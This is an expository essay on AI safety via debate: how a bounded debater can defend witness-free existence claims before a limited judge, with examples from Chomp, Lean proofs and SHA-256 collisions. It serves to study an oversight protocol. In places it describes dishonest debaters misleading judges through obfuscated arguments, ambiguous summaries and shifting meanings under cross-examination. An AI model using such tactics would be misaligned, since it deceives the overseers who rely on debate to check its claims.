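# Existence claims without a witness in AI debate: pigeonhole, counting, probabilistic and contradiction arguments before a limited judge

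## Existence claims, witnesses and the rules of debate

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a human or a simple program, decides which wins. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models by having them debate copies of themselves, with each learning to maximise its chance of winning. The method rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving et al. regarded as an empirical question for any particular setting.

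Many claims that debaters might argue about are existence claims, which say that there is an x with property P. For example, a debater might claim that some input crashes a program, or that some molecule passes a set of tests. A particular x that has the property is called a witness. The usual way to win an argument about existence is to produce a witness. But mathematicians have long proved existence claims without producing one, and an AI system could argue in the same way that, for example, another model must make errors somewhere. The standard rules of debate allow for a witness but don't obviously accommodate this kind of argument.

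### "There is" and "for all" as moves in a game

The judge can make only elementary checks, which are single small steps that the judge can verify directly, such as comparing two numbers or answering one question of judgement. The debaters have to reduce everything else to such checks.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a long software change and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first model traces the function on that input, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A human can then settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without reading the code.

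This kind of debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues compare it to a game of Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, which nobody could show to a novice. But a novice can count the score at the end of one game between two strong players, and that game, which is one path through the tree, is evidence about the whole tree.

The analogy has an exact version in logic. The debater who asserts the claim is the defender, and the one who disputes it is the opponent (Alice and Bob in much of the literature). Suppose the claim is "there is an x such that for every y, H(x, y) holds", where the judge can check H for any given x and y. The defender makes the "there is" move by choosing x. The opponent sees x and makes the "for all" move by choosing the y most likely to make H(x, y) false. The judge then checks H(x, y) for the chosen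 values. If the claim is true, the defender can choose an x for which H(x, y) holds whatever y the opponent picks.

Longer debates handle longer alternations of the two phrases. In a one-move debate, the defender shows an x and the judge checks it. Yes-or-no questions of this kind form the class NP. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponential time.

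Debating the claim that no circuit with at most 30,000 logic gates computes some particular yes-or-no function of 20 input bits takes three moves. The claim is that there is a function f such that, for every circuit C within that limit, f and C disagree on some input. The defender writes f down as a table of 1,048,576 bits, one for each input. The opponent offers a circuit. The defender names an input, and the judge compares the circuit's output on it with the table's entry. The judge doesn't have to run the circuit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if one debater writes out the value of every gate and the other names a gate with a wrong value, the judge can decide after reading log₂(30,000) + 3 bits, or about 18.

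All of this assumes perfect play. The 2018 proposal allows the debaters unlimited computing power, so the defender can find a good x if one exists, and the opponent can find a good reply if one exists. Real models have limited computing power, so one of them may know that a witness exists but be unable to find it.

### The witness rule

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) rebuilt the theory for debaters with limited computing power in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their approach is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time, not much more than it would take to solve the problem directly, and the judge needs far less. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

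They also changed the model of the judge. Many useful checks include a black-box judgement, which is a human verdict or a measurement that the participants can request but whose inner workings they cannot inspect. An example is a verdict on whether a medical trial has a clear methodological flaw. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) adds a physician's opinion on a set of records and a laboratory test of a molecule. Black boxes matter because the best-known theorems about checking a single powerful prover apply to tasks defined with mathematical precision, and some of the main ones become false once the computation contains black-box questions. Adding a second debater with the opposite interest makes efficient checking possible again.

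For an existence claim, the protocol runs as follows.

1. The defender outputs a claimed witness w.
2. The defender writes out the complete check that w has the property, step by step, with a predicted answer to every question of judgement that comes up on the way.
3. The opponent names one step of this transcript as wrong.
4. The judge reads that step and the few earlier entries it depends on, and asks at most one black-box question. If the step is correct the defender wins, and if not the opponent wins.

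The reasoning behind it is short. If w really is a witness, an honest transcript contains no wrong step and the opponent has nothing to name. If w is not a witness, then any transcript that ends in "accepted" must go wrong somewhere, and the opponent finds the place by running the same check and comparing. For a check of a million steps the opponent's message is a number of 20 bits, and the judge's share of the work stays at one step. (When human answers vary from one person to the next, the defender states a probability at each step. In the version that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses, the opponent may halt the debate at a step it disputes, and the defender wins if no halt comes.)

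The witness can be large and informal. In an example from the 2023 paper, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The witness is a research plan with a justification for each part. Checking it means going through the justification and then carrying out the plan, which requires many judgements.

The opponent has to defeat only the w that the defender offers and never has to show that no witness exists, so a defender who offers a bad witness for a true claim loses. The theorem covers honest debaters who receive the witness as part of their input, and it does not address how they would obtain it.

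### Proofs that produce no instance

A non-constructive proof shows that a witness exists but does not produce one or give a feasible way to find one. David Hilbert's existence theorems made the style famous, and his student Hermann Weyl remarked that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*. Four patterns of argument account for most of the cases that matter in debate.

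- *Pigeonhole.* A function that turns every 512-bit string into a 256-bit string must give two different strings the same output, because there are more inputs than outputs. For the functions of this kind that cryptographers still trust, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a pair.
- *Counting.* There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20 bits and fewer than 2 to the power 1,020,000 circuits with at most 30,000 gates, so some function has no circuit of that size. Nobody learns from the two numbers which function it is.
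- *The probabilistic method.* Toss a coin for every pair among 100 people to decide whether the two know each other: there are about 17.3 trillion groups of ten, each has a chance of 1 in 17.6 trillion of being all acquaintances or all strangers, and the expected number of such groups is therefore 0.98. Since the average is below one, at least one pattern of acquaintance contains no such group, though the calculation gives no pattern.
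- *Contradiction.* In the board game Hex, which cannot end in a draw, the first player must have a winning strategy, because if the second player had one the first player could make any opening move and then copy it, and both would win. The argument contains no advice on how to play.

Some mathematicians do not count these arguments as proofs of existence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* (1997), constructive mathematics takes "there exists" strictly to mean "we can construct", so a proof must supply a method that computes an object and confirms that it has the property. The witness rule for the defender is similar but stricter in one respect. A constructivist can accept "go through all the 512-bit strings until two of them collide" as a method because the search is certain to end, but a bounded debater could never finish it.

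Judges in current experiments may accept an existence proof that gives no witness. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trains models on feedback from AI judges, includes instructions that let a debater use well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but treat a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without a complete proof. A judge who followed them would presumably accept the pigeonhole principle without proof. But the defender would have to prove a research-level existence theorem in full, and the opponent could then attack any line of the proof.

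### Why the judge may see no usable instance

The absence of an instance has several possible causes, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

There may be no practical way for anyone to find the witness. Chiesa and colleagues describe a table of random bits with m columns and 2 to the power m rows, and the claim that some row consists entirely of zeros. Anyone given the label of such a row can confirm the claim by reading its m entries. Without the label, no method is better than trying rows. At m = 10, searching the table's 1,024 rows is trivial. At m = 100, a machine that tried a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. The colliding strings in the pigeonhole example are also infeasible to find, but they certainly exist, whereas a random table may have no row of zeros.

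In other cases a debater can produce an instance, but nobody can check that it has the property. The irregular function of 20 bits is an example. Only a vanishing share of all functions have a circuit with 30,000 gates, so a table that the defender fills in by tossing a coin 1,048,576 times almost certainly has no such circuit. To confirm this, somebody would have to rule out every circuit of that size. Mathematicians are very far from being able to do this even for functions that they can describe explicitly, for which the best known lower bound is about five gates per input bit, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026). *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises a similar possibility for human judgement under the 2023 protocol. A model may have learned a short cut that settles a question in a few steps, none of which a person could assess, while an argument in steps that people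 can assess might be about as long as the model's entire training data.

In other cases, someone knows the witness but withholds it. For example, an employer may want assurance that there are medical records supporting the verdict "fit to work at heights", but the employee does not want to hand them over. Or a company may claim to have a molecule with certain properties but keep its structure a trade secret.

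Finally, a proof may narrow the search to a few candidates and leave open which of them is the right one. The textbook case, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses, is the claim that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Consider √2 raised to the power √2. If this number is rational, it is itself the example. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 once more, and the result is exactly 2. One of the two pairs works, and the argument gives no means of telling which. (Mathematicians do know, by a separate and much harder proof, that the number is irrational.)

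The witness rule handles the confidential molecule crudely: the defender can win by following the protocol, but reveals the secret in step 1. In the other cases the rule fails, at different points. A defender who cannot find a witness has nothing to output. The defender with the random function can output a witness but cannot write the transcript that should follow. With the powers of √2, the defender must choose one pair, and may lose a debate about a true claim by choosing the wrong one. This last difficulty is partly the problem of checking, since a defender who could check both candidates would name the correct one. It becomes a separate obstacle when there are trillions of candidates.

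None of this arises in the 2018 model as long as the domain is finite. A debater with unlimited computing power can read the whole table, find the colliding strings and test every circuit, so the defender of a true existence claim has a winning move however the claim was proved. A bounded debater, however, can lose while defending a true claim, as Hex shows. Irving and colleagues suggest that two agents could settle whether a game of Go is a win for the first player by playing it, and the same would work for Hex between perfect players. But on a large board, a bounded defender who is certain from the proof that the first player can win may still move first and lose to a stronger opponent, and the judge would then reject a theorem.

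Bounded opponents create the opposite problem. If the defender writes down a table that does have a small circuit, the opponent may be unable to find the circuit, and the false claim that there is none stands. The opponent is in a similar position in an obfuscated argument, where it knows that some step is false but cannot locate it. Over an infinite domain, even unlimited computing power may not help. A search that has found nothing so far may go on for ever, some real numbers have no finite description for a debater to output, and no number of decimal places would settle whether √2 to the power √2 is rational.

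Non-constructive proofs therefore help a defender most in debates where the witness rule fails. What can the defender offer instead of a witness that still gives the opponent a definite step to attack and the judge an elementary check to make? If the defender wins this way, what does the judge then know about an instance that nobody has shown?

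## Defending a proof when there is no instance to show

A defender who has a proof but no witness can submit the proof as a derivation, a numbered list of lines ending in the existence claim. Each line is either a premise or a consequence of earlier lines under a rule, and the judge has accepted the premises and rules beforehand. The opponent names one line. The judge reads it and the earlier lines it cites, then decides whether it follows. The defender wins if it does, and otherwise the opponent wins.

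The witness rule also ends with the judge checking one step, but there the steps record a test of some particular w. A derivation can reach its last line without mentioning any particular object. True premises and sound rules never lead to a false conclusion, so every derivation of a false claim has a bad line in it. The opponent can look for that line by reading from the top, and never has to search for a witness or prove that there is none. (This assumes that the opponent can assess each line, which fails for some long and obscure arguments.)

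### Chomp on the board and on paper

In the game of Chomp, two players take turns eating from a rectangular bar of chocolate whose top-left square is poisoned. On each turn, a player chooses a square and eats it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever eats the poison loses. The first player can force a win on every bar with more than one square. The proof uses strategy stealing, as the one for Hex does. Written as a derivation, it might run like this.

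1. The game always ends and has no draws, so in every position one of the two players can force a win.
2. Suppose the first player opens by eating only the bottom-right square. Either this opening wins, or the second player has a winning reply.
3. Every possible reply would have removed the bottom-right square anyway. So the small opening followed by the reply leaves the same board as the reply alone.
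4. If the reply wins for the second player, the same bite would therefore have won for the first player as an opening.
5. In either case, the first player has a winning opening.

None of the five lines contains a winning opening. An opponent who attacks line 3 has to name a square whose bite would miss the bottom-right corner, and the judge can see that none exists. If the opponent attacks line 1, the defender has to supply a short sub-proof that works up from the smallest positions. A defender who claims the theorem for all bars loses at line 2, because on a one-square bar the bottom-right square is the poison. A version that began by supposing that no winning opening exists would also need double-negation elimination among the accepted rules.

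The debaters could instead settle the claim by playing the game. The defender moves first, the opponent replies, and the judge checks that each bite is legal and sees who eats the poison. This is just as easy for the judge, but the defender now has to find a winning first move and a winning reply to everything the opponent does. *Combinatorial Game Complexity* (2015) notes that it is trivial to say who wins Chomp, but nobody has a fast algorithm for finding the winning first move. Bodwin and Grossman (2019) proved in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* that finding such a move is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE) for a family of games that includes Chomp, though Chomp itself could be easier.

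Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, proved that opening at row 2, column 2 wins exactly when the bar is square. On a square bar, that bite leaves two arms of equal length that meet at the poison, and the first player then copies each of the second player's bites in the other arm. A defender who knows this can win on a 50 by 50 bar by playing. The strategy fails on a 50 by 51 bar, which has about 2 × 10^29 positions. Padhi, who worked with the language model Claude, found three winning openings on a 10 by 42 bar with a program that works through positions in order, but that bar has only about 16 billion positions. On the 50 by 51 bar, a bounded defender should decline to play and submit the five-line proof, which is the same for every size.

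Bodwin and Grossman also show how little such a proof can reveal. Any two-player game without draws can be given a new first step, in which the first player chooses which side to play. The first player can certainly win the new game, since one of the two sides wins the old one. The proof takes two lines, but finding the right choice means working out which side wins the old game, and a judge who certifies the claim learns nothing about that.

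### Whose argument the judge examines

The defender's advantage depends on the rules directing the debate to the derivation. In *Writeup*, a report on 2019 research in which people debated physics puzzles, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the honest side loses. The question is whether any binary string has a property Q. The honest debater has an argument that one must exist, but doesn't know which string it is. The dishonest debater answers that none exists, because none begins with 0 and none begins with 1. If the debate moves on to this answer, the honest debater has to say which of those two claims is false, then do the same for the second bit, and so on, and can only guess each time. If only one string has Q and it is 100 bits long, the chance of guessing every bit correctly is 1 in 2 to the power 100.

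If the debate stays on the honest debater's argument, the dishonest debater has to find a bad line in it, and there is none. The 2019 rules deliberately made things harder for the honest debater by letting the dishonest one choose which disagreement to pursue. For existence claims, it seems better to fix in advance that the judge examines the defender's derivation. A defender who has a true claim but no proof of it will then lose, as a mathematician would in the same position.

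### How much the judge has to read

A judge can easily check five lines, but a research proof in full formal detail can run to millions of steps. One way to shorten the judge's work is bisection, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2023 for long computations. The defender states what has been established by the midpoint, the opponent says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on the chosen half. Twenty rounds narrow a million-line derivation to a single line.

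However, the judge has to read every midpoint statement. For a computation, the statement is the machine's entire memory at that moment, and for a derivation it is every earlier result that a later line will still use. If 10,000 results are in use at each midpoint, the judge reads up to 200,000 to check one line. The defender could summarise them, but summaries are ambiguous, and ambiguity defeated the honest side in many of the 2019 debates. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. If challenged on whether the displacement increases, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, and if challenged on whether the water spills, that it meant the ice together with the air.

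Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to deal with this. The opponent may question a copy of the defender from the moment it made the statement, before it could know which half the opponent would attack. With a language model, this only requires deleting the later messages from its context. If copies always give the same meaning, the opponent attacks whichever half is false under that meaning. If they give different meanings, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The method also applies to derivations too long to write out. The opponent asks one copy for line 412,007 and others for the lines it cites, and the copies cannot coordinate their answers. For debaters with unlimited computing power, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of questions whose witnesses may be exponentially long.

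In 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a question correctly. Their main theorem is that, for a question n bits long, O(log n) bits suffice for everything that debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide. To prove this, they apply their gate-by-gate circuit check to the judge. Instead of leaving the verdict to the judge after an ordinary debate, the debaters run the check on a circuit that computes the verdict. If the circuit has m gates, the judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits.

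A program that checks derivations can be written as such a circuit, so in principle the judge can decide a debate over a formal derivation without reading even one whole line. The 2026 paper gives a figure of about 20 bits read for a million-bit input. That is the minimum for a question that depends on all its input, and the judge would need to read 43 bits if the checker's circuit grew with the square of the input length. Letting the judge choose bits at random would lower the minimum by at most about three bits.

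Only the judge has less to read. Doubling the length of a derivation adds one bit to the judge's reading but doubles the opponent's. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper lists the case of bounded computing power as open. When the lines are in English, whether one follows from another is a black-box judgement, so the judge has to read the whole line rather than a few bits of it.

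### Questions with no determined answer

After an existence claim, a proof often continues with "let x be such an object". The rule behind this phrase lets the defender name an object with property P and use only P and whatever follows from it. Suppose the defender has proved that the first player can win Chomp and continues with "let w be a winning opening". If the opponent asks which row w is in, an honest defender will answer that the proof does not determine it.

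A judge used to the witness rule may take this for evasion. Barnes and colleagues suggest that a debater who won't say whether some claim C is true may not rely on C afterwards, and that the opponent can quote the refusal if the debater does. Under this rule, answering "not determined" limits what the defender can argue later. If line 30 needs w to be in row 4, the opponent quotes the earlier answer and wins. A reader's comment on the writeup compares a slippery debater to someone in a word-guessing game who changes the word whenever the guesses get close. That player is cheating because they claim to have chosen a word, which a defender who said at the start that nobody had chosen one does not.

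The answer should mean "not determined by the lines so far", because there may well be a fact of the matter. Sheiner (2026) proved in *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* that every bar with three rows has exactly one winning opening. On a 3 by 7 bar, it lies in the third row. A defender who has only the strategy-stealing proof cannot derive this, so they truthfully answer that the proof leaves the row open. But on the 8 by 10 bar, two openings win, according to Padhi, so even someone who knew everything about that bar couldn't say which of them w is.

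This creates a problem for cross-examination. Two honest copies asked for a winning opening on the 8 by 10 bar may name different squares, both correctly. Another comment on the writeup proposes that a debater should lose whenever two copies give different answers to a yes-or-no question, but notes that honest debaters would also lose if the question were obscure enough. With non-constructive proofs, the question needn't be obscure. The proof about powers of √2, for instance, leaves two candidates. If the judge insists that each copy name one, the copies may well choose differently, and a consistency test would reject a correct proof.

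It would be better to question the copies about the lines of the proof. For example, both copies will agree that line 4 means at least one of the two candidates works, and that no line specifies which. They need to agree on a candidate only if a later line uses a specific one.

The theorem that √2 to the power √2 is irrational, known since the 1930s, settles which candidate pair works. A defender who adds it as a premise can name the pair, and a copy that then names the other one has made a mistake. An easier witness is √2 raised to the power log₂ 9, which is exactly 3. The exponent is irrational because positive whole powers of 2 are even and those of 9 are odd, so the two are never equal. Since one proof of a claim may lack an instance that another proof provides, a judge who wants an instance can reasonably ask whether the defender has another proof.

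### What a proof assistant adds

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Most AI provers now use one called Lean. Its core checks every line, so the opponent doesn't have to find a bad line and the judge doesn't have to confirm that it is bad.

Lean also explicitly distinguishes an existence claim from a witness. An existence claim is a proposition that some x has property P. Other proofs can use it, but no program can extract x from it. A program can read x from a different kind of object, a pair containing x and a proof that x has P. The five lines on Chomp would give the proposition, while a search through all the positions would give the pair.

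Lean's axiom `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a collection is not empty and returns a member. But Lean requires the label `noncomputable` on an ordinary definition that takes its value from this axiom, and nobody can run the definition to print an opening move. In general, Lean can prove only that the chosen member belongs to the collection, which is the formal counterpart of answering "not determined". The axiom also suggests a way to keep copies consistent. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the axiom returns the same member wherever the proposition is used. Two copies could likewise refer to "the opening chosen in line 6" and mean the same opening, although neither could identify it.

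Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, but the list is a poor test of whether its proof provides an instance. Lean derives the law of excluded middle from `Classical.choice`, and its main library, mathlib, uses that law freely, even in proofs that do provide an instance.

AI systems produced formal proofs of this kind in 2026. The best known concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of the pairs, and trees, which are connected graphs without loops. Erdős and Sós conjectured in the 1960s that if the points of a graph have more than t − 2 edges each on average, the graph contains every tree with t points. Cummings (2026), in *The Erdős–Sós Conjecture*, explains GPT-6 Astra's proof, which has a Lean version. The proof fixes one point of the tree as its root, then reveals the graph's points one at a time in some order, stopping once a copy of the tree has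 appeared with its root at the first point. It shows that the number of neighbours of the first point revealed before the stop averages at most t − 2 over all possible orders. If the graph contained no copy of the tree, the process would never stop early, so every neighbour would be counted and the average would equal the graph's average number of edges per point, which is more than t − 2.

Consider a graph with six points and ten edges, and trees with five points. The graph's points can be put in 720 orders. If one of these trees were missing from the graph, the counts would add up to 2,400, but the argument limits them to 2,160. The graph therefore contains every such tree, though neither total shows where. *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026), by mathematicians who had been working on a related conjecture, extends the argument to that conjecture and cites a Lean version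 of the extension. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes another case, an 8,513-line AI-written formalisation of a paper on irrational sums. One of that paper's theorems asserts that certain integer sequences exist, by what *LeanMarathon* calls a non-constructive covering argument.

A Lean file may contain an unfinished proof, because Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with a warning. *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (Gabriel R., 2026) examines an AI-written file on the grasshopper problem, which asks for a proof that a grasshopper can always order its jumps to avoid a set of forbidden points. The file had four verified lemmas, but the main theorem had a `sorry` in place of its proof, which an opponent could point out at once. The file lacked the counting step that would have combined the lemmas.

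A formal statement that differs from the English claim is harder to guard against. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an AI system produced a Lean proof, but people on a forum then identified a different version as the real problem, and the system had to prove that one too. The English argument may also differ from the formal one. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), the mathematicians found a gap in ChatGPT's written proof only after the Lean proof was complete. The formalising system had replaced the faulty step with one that worked. Checking for such differences by reading the formal proof is laborious. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs and found that 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared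 with 13% in mathlib.

Once Lean has accepted a proof, an opponent's best target is the unwritten claim that the formal statement means what the English says. Whether it does is a black-box judgement, but the opponent may be able to reduce it to an elementary check. In the Erdős–Sós project, for example, Cummings notes that the Lean theorem offered for outside comparison requires a graph with n points to have at least (t − 2)n/2 + 1 edges, where t is the number of points in the tree, while the conjecture requires only more than (t − 2)n/2. A graph in which two adjacent points are each joined to the same five others, with no other edges, has seven points and 11 edges. For trees with five points, the conjecture requires more than 10.5 edges and the Lean theorem requires at least 11.5, so the conjecture covers this graph and the theorem doesn't. The defender can repair the gap, because a lemma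 in the same Lean proof gives the sharper bound.

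## Pigeonhole claims

Some of the shortest derivations available to a defender use the pigeonhole principle. If every object goes into a place and there are more objects than places, then two objects share a place. For example, we can know without asking for anyone's birthday that two people in any group of 367 have the same one, because there are only 366 possible dates.

As a derivation, the argument has four premises.

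1. There are at least N different objects.
2. The list of places has at most M entries.
3. The rule gives every object exactly one place, and that place is on the list.
4. N is greater than M.

It follows that two objects share a place. The existence claim now rests on a comparison of two sizes and the "for all" claim in line 3, which a single counterexample refutes. The defender doesn't have to produce the pair, but an opponent who disputes line 3 has to name an object, and the judge then checks where that object goes.

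Line 3 may be false even if the opponent names no counterexample. A program might return an unlisted output on just one of 2^257 inputs, which a bounded opponent would have almost no chance of finding by trial. So the defender should derive line 3 from how the rule works, and the judge should not accept it merely because nobody has refuted it.

### Collisions in SHA-256

SHA-256 is a US federal standard for turning a message into a 256-bit fingerprint. Two messages with the same fingerprint form a collision, and many uses of the function are safe only as long as nobody can find one. According to TU Graz's *SHA-256/224*, the function accepts any message shorter than 2^64 bits, so messages of 257 bits are allowed. There are 2^257 of these and at most 2^256 fingerprints, so collisions must exist.

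The judge can check this without running the function. Its last operation joins eight blocks of 32 bits, and 8 × 32 is 256, whatever happened in the 64 steps of mixing before that. Both sizes are powers of two, so the judge only has to compare 257 with 256. (In other arguments the sizes are much harder to establish and need proofs of their own.)

The generic way to find a collision is to compute fingerprints until one repeats. After q messages there are about q²/2 pairs, and if fingerprints behave like random strings, each pair has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching. The searcher therefore needs about 2^128 evaluations for a reasonable chance of success, which would take roughly 11 trillion years on a machine that made a billion billion evaluations a second.

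Colliding messages are common, though. At most 2^256 − 1 fingerprints can belong to exactly one 257-bit message, because if all 2^256 did, there would be only 2^256 messages, not 2^257. So more than half of the messages share their fingerprint with another message of the same length. A defender who picks a 257-bit message at random will more likely than not pick one half of a colliding pair, but will have no feasible way to find the other half.

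Cryptanalysts measure their progress on versions of the function with fewer steps. *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, 2025) lists practical collisions for 27 steps in 2011 and 28 in 2013. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raised the record to 31, and *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised it to 35. Theoretical attacks reached 31 steps in 2013 and stayed there until *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 37.

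The furthest of these attacks on SHA-256 covers 38 steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, estimate that it would take 2^104.3 operations, about 14 million times fewer than the generic search but still far too many to carry out. They estimate only 2^58.1 operations for 36 steps, which makes finding an actual colliding pair feasible. The 39 steps in the title refer to a result for the related function SHA-512, and their method does not give an effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-256.

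For the 31-step version, a defender can follow the witness rule by handing over two messages, and the judge compares their fingerprints. For the full function, the defender has to argue that there are more possible messages than fingerprints. That argument is the same for 31, 38 or 64 steps because the output always has 256 bits, so a judge who certifies it learns nothing about how hard the collisions are to find.

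### Where the opponent can attack

Suppose the defender wants to show that two readable documents collide. It drafts a contract with 257 spots where either of two wordings will do, which gives 2^257 versions with the same meaning. There are only 2^256 fingerprints, so two versions must share one. The opponent can attack line 1 by looking for versions that the defender has counted twice. If the two wordings at one spot are identical, there are at most 2^256 different versions, and the argument fails. To show this, the opponent names two sets of choices that produce the same text, and the judge compares the texts.

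A pigeonhole argument can survive a double count. Suppose instead that two neighbouring spots each offer an optional "very". The four combinations give only three different texts, because a single "very" produces the same text in either spot. The count falls to 3 × 2^255, which is still more than 2^256. The opponent has found a false line, but the defender could correct the number and keep the conclusion.

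One mistake people make about file compression is to leave out some of the places, which here are the possible outputs. Suppose the defender claims that a compression program must turn two different 20-bit files into the same output, so that nobody could restore both. There are 1,048,576 such files and only 1,048,575 shorter ones, counting the empty file, so the argument works if the program shortens every 20-bit file. But a real program that can restore every file leaves some of them at the same length or makes them longer. The opponent runs the program on one of these, and the judge sees an output of 20 bits or more, which the defender didn't count. One such example is enough to defeat the argument because the 20-bit files outnumber the shorter ones by only one.

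Line 3 also fails if the rule is not a function. Suppose a language model sorts 257 letters into 256 categories. In any single run, at least two letters get the same category. But if the model samples its answers at random, letter 31 may get category 12 in one run and category 90 in the next, and the pair that shares a category may change too. The opponent can request the category of letter 31 twice and show the judge two different answers. The defender would then lose if they had claimed that the same two letters share a category in every run, but would be right if they had claimed only that two letters shared one in a single recorded run.

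A program can also fail to give an object a place by running forever. The opponent can name the input that causes this, but the judge can't verify in one step that the program will never stop. The defender can avoid this problem by including a time limit in line 3, for example "returns a listed output within a million steps". The judge can then settle a challenge by checking the program's state at step one million, using the methods for long computations from earlier sections.

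Finally, the defender can make an off-by-one error. A thermometer that shows whole degrees from −40 to 85 has 126 possible readings, because zero counts too, so 126 measurements could all be different. A defender who subtracted and got 125 would wrongly conclude that two of them agree. With SHA-256, the same kind of mistake would be to use 256-bit messages. There are as many of these as there are fingerprints, so the principle doesn't guarantee a collision. Two of the messages almost certainly share a fingerprint, but the defender can't prove this from the sizes alone.

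### Why a guaranteed pair can be hard to find

In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou defined PPP, a class of search problems in which the pigeonhole principle guarantees an answer. In its central problem, Pigeon, the input is a circuit that maps n bits to n bits, and the task is to find either an input whose output is all zeros or two different inputs with the same output. If no input gives all zeros, the 2^n inputs have only 2^n − 1 possible outputs, so two inputs must have the same one. PPP contains every search problem that can be translated into Pigeon in polynomial time (*The PPP-completeness of the Ward-Szabo theorem*, 2025).

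Emil Jeřábek introduced the weak version, PWPP. Here the circuit maps n bits to n − 1 bits, so there are twice as many inputs as possible outputs, and the task is to find a collision. SHA-256 restricted to 257-bit messages is an example of such a circuit. Every problem in PWPP is also in PPP, because we can attach a 1 to the end of each output. The circuit then has n output bits and never produces all zeros, so any answer to Pigeon must be a collision.

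Some problems in PPP don't involve fingerprints. Any ten different whole numbers from 1 to 100 form 1,023 non-empty groups, and no group adds up to more than 955, so two groups must have the same sum. A computer can quickly try all 1,023 groups. With several hundred very large numbers, the pigeonhole principle can still guarantee two groups with equal sums, but there are too many groups to try. Finding two such groups is the problem Equal Sums, which *Subexponential Algorithms for Total Search Problems in the Dense Pigeonhole Regime* (2026) lists among the natural members of PPP.

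The guarantee that a collision exists doesn't help with finding one, because its proof uses only the lengths of the inputs and outputs. The same proof works for every circuit with those lengths, including one designed to hide its collisions, so it doesn't show where they are. Search methods that also ignore the circuit's internal structure have to enumerate or sample inputs, and their worst-case running time is exponential in the number of output bits. The search is still easy when outputs are very short. If they have 10 bits, any 1,025 different inputs include a collision. *PPP-Completeness and Extremal Combinatorics* (2022) notes that functions that shrink their inputs this drastically are easy cases.

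Nobody has proved that the search is hard in general. Anyone can check a proposed collision quickly, so these problems would all be easy if P = NP. Researchers have instead proved links between one kind of hardness and another. In *PPP-Completeness with Connections to Cryptography* (2018), Sotiraki, Zampetakis and Zirdelis constructed a family of hash functions and showed that, if worst-case collision-resistant hash functions exist at all, no efficient method can find a collision for every member of the family. *Quantum Advantage from One-Way Functions* (2023) includes a proof that a certain kind of collision-resistant hash function exists if and only if PWPP contains a problem that no efficient randomised algorithm can solve.

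Beliefs about which problems are hard can change quickly. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that solving a standard logic problem takes exponential time. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the company had checked the proof in Lean but that no independent expert had validated it. The claimed algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so it would not show that P = NP. Such a breakthrough might one day let a debater find instances that are now out of reach, but it would not affect a pigeonhole derivation, which does not assume that the search is hard.

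Proofs and searches also differ when one collision depends on another. A defender can write "let x and y be a colliding pair", use them to define a second shrinking function, and conclude that this function has a collision too. This adds little to the proof, although the opponent may now ask whether the second function shrinks its inputs for every possible choice of x and y. For searches, Jeřábek showed that a single collision search can replace several independent ones. *Black-Box PWPP Is Not Turing-Closed* (2026) shows that this fails when the second search depends on the result of the first, at least for searchers who can only ask for outputs. According to *Bolzano* (2026), Pavel Hubáček obtained that result with the help of an AI research system, which suggested the nested problem used in the proof.

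### A judge who cannot add

All of this assumes that the judge accepts the pigeonhole principle and can compare two numbers, so it matters a great deal whether the rules of the debate provide for both.

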